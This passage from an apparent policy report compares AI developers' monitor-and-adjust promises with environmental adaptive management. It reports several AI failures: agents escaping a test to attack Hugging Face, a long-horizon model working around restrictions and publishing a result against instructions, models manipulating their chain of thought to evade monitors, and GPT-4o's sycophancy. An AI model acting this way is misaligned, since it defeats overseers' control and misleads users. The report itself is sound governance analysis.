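- To withdraw. The 2023 essay called for public standards on when a developer should "pull a model from production use", but did not propose any. By November 2026 OpenAI could stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. That figure is about how fast OpenAI can stop a model, and leaves open what would make it give the instruction.
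- To hold back the next system. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its frontier safety framework, defines two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

The last promise has the clearest threshold. In cybersecurity, for instance, a model is at the Critical level if, given the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that its Astra model was the company's first to reach this level.

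The required action is less clear, because "sufficiently" is a matter of judgment. OpenAI makes that judgment internally. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the leadership can accept or reject the advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The 2025 version also let OpenAI consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

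All of these limits apply before a model is released. OpenAI measures what the model can do and watches how it behaves in training, but the argument for iterative deployment is about what people do with the model after release. Neither essay names an amount of misuse, or a kind of incident, that would oblige OpenAI to withdraw a released model or delay the next. The promise to adjust after release is therefore the part closest to AM-lite. Capability thresholds have one advantage over thresholds at a mine, which is that a test can show one has been crossed before anyone is hurt.

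Iterative deployment is OpenAI's phrase, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind also release successive models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the counterparts to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes all three as voluntary. Like OpenAI's, the other two tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, so they promise more about testing a model before release than about learning from its release.

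### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to how the 2025 essay described GPT-2. OpenAI had cited the model as an example of its old thinking, when it treated weak systems with "outsized caution" because it expected a sudden leap to AGI. Brundage, who had helped plan GPT-2's release, replied that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and that none of the caution depended on expecting a leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

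The documents from 2019 mostly support him. In February, OpenAI justified its caution by pointing to spam and fake news, which people could have produced with GPT-2 itself. In May, it said in an update Brundage co-wrote that releasing the model in stages would give people time to assess each version and its effects. But OpenAI's later account also has some support. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. So GPT-2 was partly practice for AGI, but that doesn't mean OpenAI expected AGI to arrive suddenly.

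Brundage cared about the history because he feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people who worry need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" and the company otherwise keeps releasing. OpenAI's essay does not go that far, and it also says that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialized. But nobody knew in February 2019 that GPT-2 would prove harmless, and a company that counts every unneeded precaution as a mistake will gradually take fewer precautions.

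A writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, made a broader objection. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which speaks only for its author, accuses OpenAI of using scientific uncertainty as a reason to go ahead. It compares OpenAI's essay with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement on global warming, both of which stressed how much scientists still did not know. It argues that developers should wait if there is a decent chance that a superintelligent system would kill everyone, until they know how to prevent it, and that OpenAI should have to show that its plan is safe.

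OpenAI could answer that it doesn't dismiss theory, since it wants to learn from deployment "rather than just" from theory. It could add that waiting has risks too, for the reasons it gave in 2023. Both replies are fair, but they don't remove the problem. Not knowing how a model will behave is a good reason to test it, and a developer can do a great deal of testing without releasing the model to the public. A developer that justifies a release by what it will learn needs to show that public use will reveal something the tests cannot, and that any harm along the way will be small enough to repair. Kwasniak asked for similar evidence from mining companies.

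### Whether the lessons carry over

The MIRI author also points out that "continuous" progress means progress in line with past trends, which can still be very fast. OpenAI expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thinks the transformed world will probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s.

The speed of releases matters because learning takes time. If researchers need nine months to study a model, as they did with GPT-2, and the developer releases a new one every three months, two more models will be out and a third will be due by the time the lessons from the first are ready. The safeguards would be three models behind even if progress were perfectly smooth.

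Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's new systems would differ so little from its old ones. OpenAI partly concedes this in the essay, where it describes lessons from earlier models or other training methods as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also calls models that reason step by step a "new paradigm", so by its own account it could rely only partly on earlier experience for the models it was then releasing.

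In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He prefers releases in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers, because the developer can then switch it off. He also thinks the main effects of releasing ChatGPT had little to do with safety lessons. The release set off a surge of spending on AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. A release can therefore teach a developer something useful but leave it less time to apply the lesson, much as the Santee River diversion created interests that made the diversion hard to undo.

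### Pachocki's call for a slowdown

In August 2026 OpenAI temporarily slowed its work after its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay calling for "extreme caution". He expects AI systems to play a growing part in improving themselves and fears that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

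Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, and whose results become harder to interpret as the models improve. OpenAI's main way of checking a model has been to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. He reports that this is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

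He thinks no lab has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling its systems at full speed "for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He also wants policies like the Preparedness Framework to become mandatory limits that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

The essay extends the promise to building models as well as releasing them. OpenAI had earlier treated release as the risky step and public use as the source of lessons, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model, so releasing in smaller steps would not have prevented the attack. Pachocki says that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which is a larger commitment than delaying a product. It is also vaguer than the framework, because he does not say what would show that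 withholding is needed.

The account of monitoring from OpenAI's chief scientist weakens the case for iterative deployment, because a developer that cannot tell why a model behaved well learns less from its good behaviour, however carefully it released the model. He also calls for mandatory limits, which means he does not think voluntary promises are enough.

The one strong argument Pachocki still sees for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, which isn't quite right, because rivals or criminals may build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does. But the defence works only if OpenAI can trust its own models, and Pachocki himself explains why that is getting harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, praises the warning but notes that OpenAI is not trying to avoid AI that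 improves itself.

OpenAI's leaders have since adopted some of this language. Chief executive Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the company would slow down, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would start evaluating its models and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

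They still make the original argument, though. Altman said that same month that facing reality was the only known way to make AI safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report on a US conference. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

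OpenAI now says that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Confidence is harder to measure than the height of grass beside a stream, and commercial pressure may lead a company to decide that it has enough. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version would have to state what evidence justifies sufficient confidence, and what OpenAI must stop doing without it, to turn Pachocki's warning into a usable threshold.

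## What AI developers have corrected, missed and withdrawn

Outsiders can now compare some of AI developers' promises to monitor and adjust with what happened next. The record for 2025 and 2026 is thinner than the one for mines, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. But it often shows who noticed a problem, how long the developer took to respond and whether anyone could have forced it to act.

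### The GPT-4o rollback

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised virtually any idea and supported delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the effect. On Monday it started restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, so the faulty version was in use for about five days.

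OpenAI traced the problem to training. It improves its models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. For this update, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

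Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI chose to follow the users' ratings despite the testers' doubts, which it later described as "the wrong call".

The small trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. Teck would have had the same problem at West Line Creek if it had measured only total selenium. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it, so the objective had no threshold.

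OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if user ratings were good. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations, which it had not done for this update. These are sensible corrections to the procedure as well as the product, though OpenAI still decides for itself whether a problem is bad enough to block a launch.

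The rollback was also easy. OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and had the old version ready, and loud complaints from the people it wanted to please gave it a reason to act. A mining company in that position would probably make a $2 million repair too. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI can reverse an update quickly, but weak evidence that it would withdraw a profitable model that its users loved.

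### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but some plaintiffs argue that the model was already dangerous before the April update. In November 2025 two legal organizations filed seven suits in California for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too flattering and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese web page that cites the Associated Press. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

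OpenAI's account of the rollback gives the plaintiffs a little support. The company acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so it knew about the risk before the April update. That doesn't establish that it ignored warnings when it first released the model in May 2024, or that flattery caused the deaths.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints filed over two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially to parents. They cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to make people dependent on them. Another October suit concerns a woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her medication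 (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

Many of these claims are about more than GPT-4o, so they are poor evidence on whether the rollback worked. They matter more as a way for outsiders to force a correction. A court can make OpenAI pay, which raises the expected cost of leaving a fault uncorrected, but it cannot undo a death. The process is also slow, and the main claims about GPT-4o are still in dispute more than two years after its release.

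### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model was good enough to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during this limited use the model also did unwanted things that the existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, whereas this one often looked for a way around it.

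OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, after finding that it tended to lose track of them.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless when the sequence is not. The monitor can pause the work until a person has looked at it.
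- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. When it published the account on 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks without any serious evasion of the safeguards.

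Of the AI cases, this one comes closest to the six-step cycle. OpenAI started small, watched, changed the model and the safeguards, and checked the changes before going on. The check was not very demanding, because it used the kinds of misbehaviour that the safeguards were built to stop, so it is weaker evidence about new kinds. OpenAI also notes that a model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay, so some of the improvement could be luck. The company did not publish the date of the pause or a threshold that had required it, and nobody outside the company could have ordered a pause.

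Even a prompt pause did not undo everything. In one incident, the model posted a result on a public site although its instructions were to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The result was harmless and even useful, but a dangerous one could have done serious harm in the same few hours.

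OpenAI presented the episode as support for iterative deployment, and the company did learn something from real use that its tests had not shown. But that use was internal, so the case is better evidence for a long, closely monitored trial inside the company than for learning from public use.

The next day OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The disclosure shows that a company can fix one safety problem while another remains. The repaired safeguards had not necessarily failed, because the model OpenAI had paused may not have been among those involved in the attack.

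### The August slowdown and the unmonitored training

The slowdown after the attack disrupted OpenAI's work far more than the GPT-4o rollback did. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much other work on Astra, until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

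This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI will accept an expensive correction. But the correction came only after an attack on another company became public, and the promise to slow down included nothing measurable. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had started or when it expected to return to its normal pace. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A developer that pauses alone has to worry about what its rivals do in the meantime.

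*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a study published by the AI testing nonprofit METR, found that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training runs when the study began in July. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, on every model at least as capable as one it calls Sol.

OpenAI went further on disclosure in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for publishing cases in which models behave in unintended ways. It was published with six such reports from the previous six months. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. The company was still working on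 a framework to make this a rule. Requiring such a document would give staff a fixed point at which to stop and review the run, which the August slowdown lacked.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar ones. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards a model would need at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, which was a clearer promise than most of the Alberta mines had.

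Part of the policy worked. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, mainly against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build these safeguards. The company was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold for requiring them, but it acted as though they had.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, without the commitment to pause. Its main reason was that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would take the lead and it would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It had hoped that governments would have acted by the time the strictest safeguards became necessary, but they moved slowly. Some of those safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites a RAND report's conclusion that protecting a model from the most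 capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic had also struggled to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

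Anthropic has replaced its commitment to pause with several weaker ones. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but it now presents the more demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it says are not "hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. A Risk Report needs review by outside experts only in certain circumstances.

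### GovAI's verdict

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund say they disliked the new version at first and then warmed to it. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and they doubt Anthropic would face the same reaction if it admitted to high risk in a Risk Report.

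They changed their minds partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Many readers had taken the promise as unconditional, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

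They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly and published more. They prefer the last option. Using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the danger even if they added a lot. Similarly, when crossing a threshold has burdensome consequences, a company is tempted not to admit that a model has crossed it.

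Their argument for openness is good, and outsiders do learn more from the Risk Reports, including about models that Anthropic uses only internally. But the history is discouraging for anyone relying on a voluntary promise. Anthropic kept the part of its promise it could carry out alone at what it called "reasonable costs", and removed the expensive part before it fell due. An operator weighing the burden of a correction against the consequences of breaking its word would do the same, even if Anthropic's reasons were sincere.

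Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest promises it could have made without waiting for rivals, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither promise would require Anthropic to fall far behind its rivals.

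### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI put a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework ten months earlier, in April 2025. It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the level of risk in the world had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

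There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because a developer that holds back a dangerous model prevents less harm if anyone can already use another one. Requiring OpenAI to announce the change is also valuable, since outsiders would at least know about it. The exception is narrower than Anthropic's old one, which could apply when a rival was only on course to cross a threshold.

OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because it judges whether the conditions hold while it would be losing customers to the rival. A clause like this also loosens the limit just when the danger has grown. Bravus's groundwater thresholds had the same defect, because they allowed the water to fall further when the forecast was worse.

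The exceptions can also trigger one another. Suppose three developers each promise strict safeguards unless a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. If one breaks its promise, the other two may relax their safeguards without violating their policies. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic instead starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. This is more candid, but it leaves no developer obliged to strengthen its safeguards first.

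### A safeguard that had a gap for eleven months

Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons include classifiers, which are filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. In August 2026, the company published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months and that it had not noticed earlier. It now rated the risk from known types of these weapons higher than before, though still "low".

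Here the plan had a threshold and a required action, and Anthropic had taken the action. The check on whether the safeguard kept working failed, which is a problem of detection in the simple model of how corrections fail. A regulator who asked only whether the classifiers were in place would have been reassured throughout.

The public knows about the gap because Anthropic reported it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of these reports, praises the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. The praise is fair, because a developer that gets into trouble only for the faults it admits will learn to admit fewer. Anthropic's rivals may have similar gaps that nobody has reported.

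### How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

The same report led to a dispute about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. If AI speeds up the development of its successors, people have less time to find and fix the faults in each one. Anthropic revised its policy again in July 2026, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the test in that version. The test is met if Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's automation of research is plausibly the cause.

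In the spring, METR had reviewed the first Risk Report and criticized Anthropic's reliance on survey answers, which are hard to calibrate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it by itself. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public report after the first review, so the outside criticism had some effect.

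Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double in its public report, but was less confident in the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

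A difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

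On 10 November, 88 days after publishing the August report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The delay may reflect real doubt, since the July test depends partly on a forecast. It also shows how much discretion a developer has when it both makes the measurement and chooses the wording.

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything, either. Under version 3.0, the company committed to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap at that point. Earlier versions had a lower threshold, crossed when a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It dropped that threshold and the obligation in February. A company can more easily admit to crossing a threshold that places little burden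 on it, but such a threshold also does less to limit risk.

METR had unusually deep access. The operators of Alberta's oil sands mines never faced an outside reviewer who could read their private estimates and publish a disagreement. But Anthropic still controlled what the public saw. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers move faster, though METR could disclose that this had happened. Readers know that two well-informed parties interpreted the evidence somewhat differently, but they cannot check who was right.

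### The cases against the checks

OpenAI corrected GPT-4o within days because users could see the fault and the previous version was ready to restore. When only the developer could see a problem, correction depended on how carefully the developer looked and what it chose to publish.

| Case and promise | Warning | Time to respond | Response | Who could compel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025: monitor and fix | Testers' doubts before launch, then users' complaints | About five days from the start of the release | OpenAI restored the old version and changed its launch tests | Nobody directly, though users could complain or leave |
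| GPT-4o as a whole: release safely | Internal warnings, according to the plaintiffs | In dispute | In dispute | Courts, after the harm |
| Long-running model, 2026: start small and monitor | Unwanted behaviour in internal use | Not published | OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and restored limited access | Only OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training, 2026: keep safeguards ahead of capability | The attack on Hugging Face and early tests of Astra | Some restrictions at once, wider changes within weeks | A two-week pause in some training and broader monitoring | Only OpenAI, under its own framework |
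| Anthropic's classifiers: maintain protection against weapons misuse | Missed | Eleven months before Anthropic noticed | Anthropic disclosed the gap and raised its risk rating | Only Anthropic, under its own policy |
| Anthropic's research threshold: report when AI doubles the pace | Its own private estimate and METR's reviews | 88 days after the August report | Anthropic said that it had met the threshold | METR could criticize but not compel |
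| Anthropic's pause: stop if safeguards are not ready | Ambiguous tests and competition from rivals | Withdrawn after about two and a half years | Anthropic replaced it with reports and non-binding goals | Nobody outside Anthropic, under the policy |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals: keep safeguards unless a rival releases a high-risk system | A rival's release | No deadline | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards and must announce it | OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold |

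## Where the comparison between projects and AI releases holds and where it fails

The AI record is too short to show how often developers keep a promise to adjust when doing so is expensive. The environmental record can substitute for it only if AI releases share the features that made the environmental promises fail.

Scholars have applied ideas from environmental law to AI before, usually more optimistically. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, advise policymakers to draw on adaptive management, so that the rules for AI change as regulators learn more. They also warn that by the time anyone understands what a system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) makes a similar case and lists insufficient oversight among the risks. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks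 and Reactions* (2026) proposes making adaptive regulation the default for new technologies but treating extreme risks separately. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Selbst considers impact assessments, which also come from environmental law. He warns that an impact assessment for an algorithm depends on information that only its developer has, which leaves the developer a good deal of discretion.

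These works mainly advise governments on how to regulate. This report goes further by using the record of mines and dams to predict whether developers will keep their own promises. The argument for doing so, given below, and the numbers in the two worked cases do not come from these works.

### The argument

The case for expecting the same failures from AI developers is:

1. Promises to monitor and adjust often failed at mines and dams, and four features of the arrangement helped cause this. The operator did the monitoring, the thresholds were vague, the promise served to answer people who wanted to wait, and stopping became more expensive once the project was running.
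2. AI releases have the same four features.
3. Nothing else about AI releases makes up for them.
4. AI developers' promises to adjust are therefore likely to fail too.

The environmental evidence supports a link between these features and failure, but it gives no failure rate that could be applied to AI. Adaptive management of American duck hunting lacks most of these features and has succeeded, but comparing one success with a handful of disputed mines is not a controlled comparison. Olszynski's thirteen projects also do not show which feature was to blame.

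### What AI releases share with mines and dams

The developer profits from a release and also does most of the monitoring. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies' internal checks also look thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, meaning staff who check whether the company follows its own rules. Some companies may have auditors that their frameworks don't mention. Outsiders have also done little to check compliance, according to the *International AI Safety Report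 2026* (2026).

Vague thresholds are also common in AI frameworks. The median framework scored 18% overall, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. Similarly vague wording in California's smelt scheme allowed officials to respond with just a meeting. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but does not quantify "severe". The scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and they measure what companies wrote down, not what they do. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every point would score 54%, so much of the vagueness is a choice rather than a limit of the science.

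AI developers also use the promise to answer people who ask for delay, but it works differently in AI. A developer usually needs no legal finding before a release, and would probably have released most of its models without promising anything. Asking whether the approval would stand without the promise is therefore a poor test for AI. The promise may instead persuade lawmakers and the public that nobody needs to impose a limit.

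Stopping gets more expensive over time in both cases. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) cites a well-known dilemma: a technology is hard to regulate at first because regulators know little about it, and later because so many people have adopted it. But an AI company can often replace a faulty model with the previous one and keep most of its customers, whereas a closed mine earns nothing. The comparison is much closer when the correction is to stop developing more capable models, because investors have paid for those and not for the ones already on sale.

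### Where developers have it easier

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off or restore the old version within hours, faster than any mining company can refill an aquifer. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o.

The developer can also see how people use the model. Biologists may need decades to tell a decline in seabirds from ordinary fluctuation. But if a chatbot handles 500 million conversations a week and a fault affects one in 100,000, the developer will have 5,000 examples after one week, though somebody still has to look for them.

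Frequent releases make real experiments possible. Like Walters's manager with ten lakes, a developer can give an update to a small share of its users and leave everyone else on the old version. With millions of users, it may be able to detect even a small change. This is closer to active adaptive management than most mines could get, if the developer measures harm as well as whether users like the answers.

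Users can also punish a failure by leaving. Steelmakers that buy Elk Valley coal don't have to live with the selenium, whereas a person who gets bad advice from a chatbot has a direct reason to complain. But customers punish only the failures they notice and dislike. The victims of a fraud committed with a model's help may never have used the model, and Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems do.

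### Where they have it harder

A regulator can enforce the promises in a mining permit. British Columbia could penalize Teck for its late treatment plant, and Queensland could order Bravus not to start mining underground. An AI developer often doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model, which is unusual for a product that might do serious harm. Kaminski notes that licensing is a common precaution, and cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which considers data on safety and effectiveness before it approves a drug. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to developers' frameworks, but a duty to publish a framework does not give anyone the power to refuse a release.

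Lessons about AI models also go out of date faster. The aquifer under a mine stays the same, so each year of measurements adds to the last, but an AI developer studies one model and then releases a different one. Kolt and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, when previous models had solved 2%. Studying only those earlier models would have given a poor idea of what o3 could do.

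Competition makes AI developers less willing to stop, in a way that has no close parallel in mining. If Bravus stops pumping, the springs beside its mine are safer whatever other companies do. An AI developer that holds back a dangerous model cannot be sure that doing so makes people safer, because a rival may release a similar one. Google DeepMind's framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, states that its measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem".

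The point is fair, but it is also a convenient excuse. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them lower their standards together. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports a related argument by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

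### A chatbot update and a model with published weights

Some differences make monitoring and adjustment work better for AI releases than for projects, and others make them work worse. Which differences matter depends largely on how the developer releases the model. The formula used earlier for mines helps show this. It multiplies detection (*D*), time (*T*), action (*A*) and the share of the harm that the action can undo (*R*). All the numbers here are illustrative.

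The first example is a chatbot that its developer runs on its own computers. An update makes it give advice that users can easily recognize as bad. They complain within days, and the developer has the old version ready and little reason to keep the new one, so *D*, *T* and *A* are each 0.9. *R* is 0.8 because restoring the old version prevents further harm but doesn't help people who have already followed the advice.

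Suppose a developer publishes the weights, or parameters, of a model that is good at breaking into computers. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The developer has no log of what they do and may learn of an attack only from the victims or the police, so *D* is 0.4 and *T* is 0.5. It can easily take down the download page, though that would mean admitting a mistake, so *A* is 0.7. *R* is only 0.1 because taking down the page doesn't affect anyone who already has a copy, although a warning might help some potential victims fix their software.

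| Release | *D* | *T* | *A* | *R* | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot update with an obvious fault | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 58% |
| Chatbot update with a fault that is hard to notice | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 19% |
| Chatbot update with a hidden fault that is also expensive to remove | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | about 6% |
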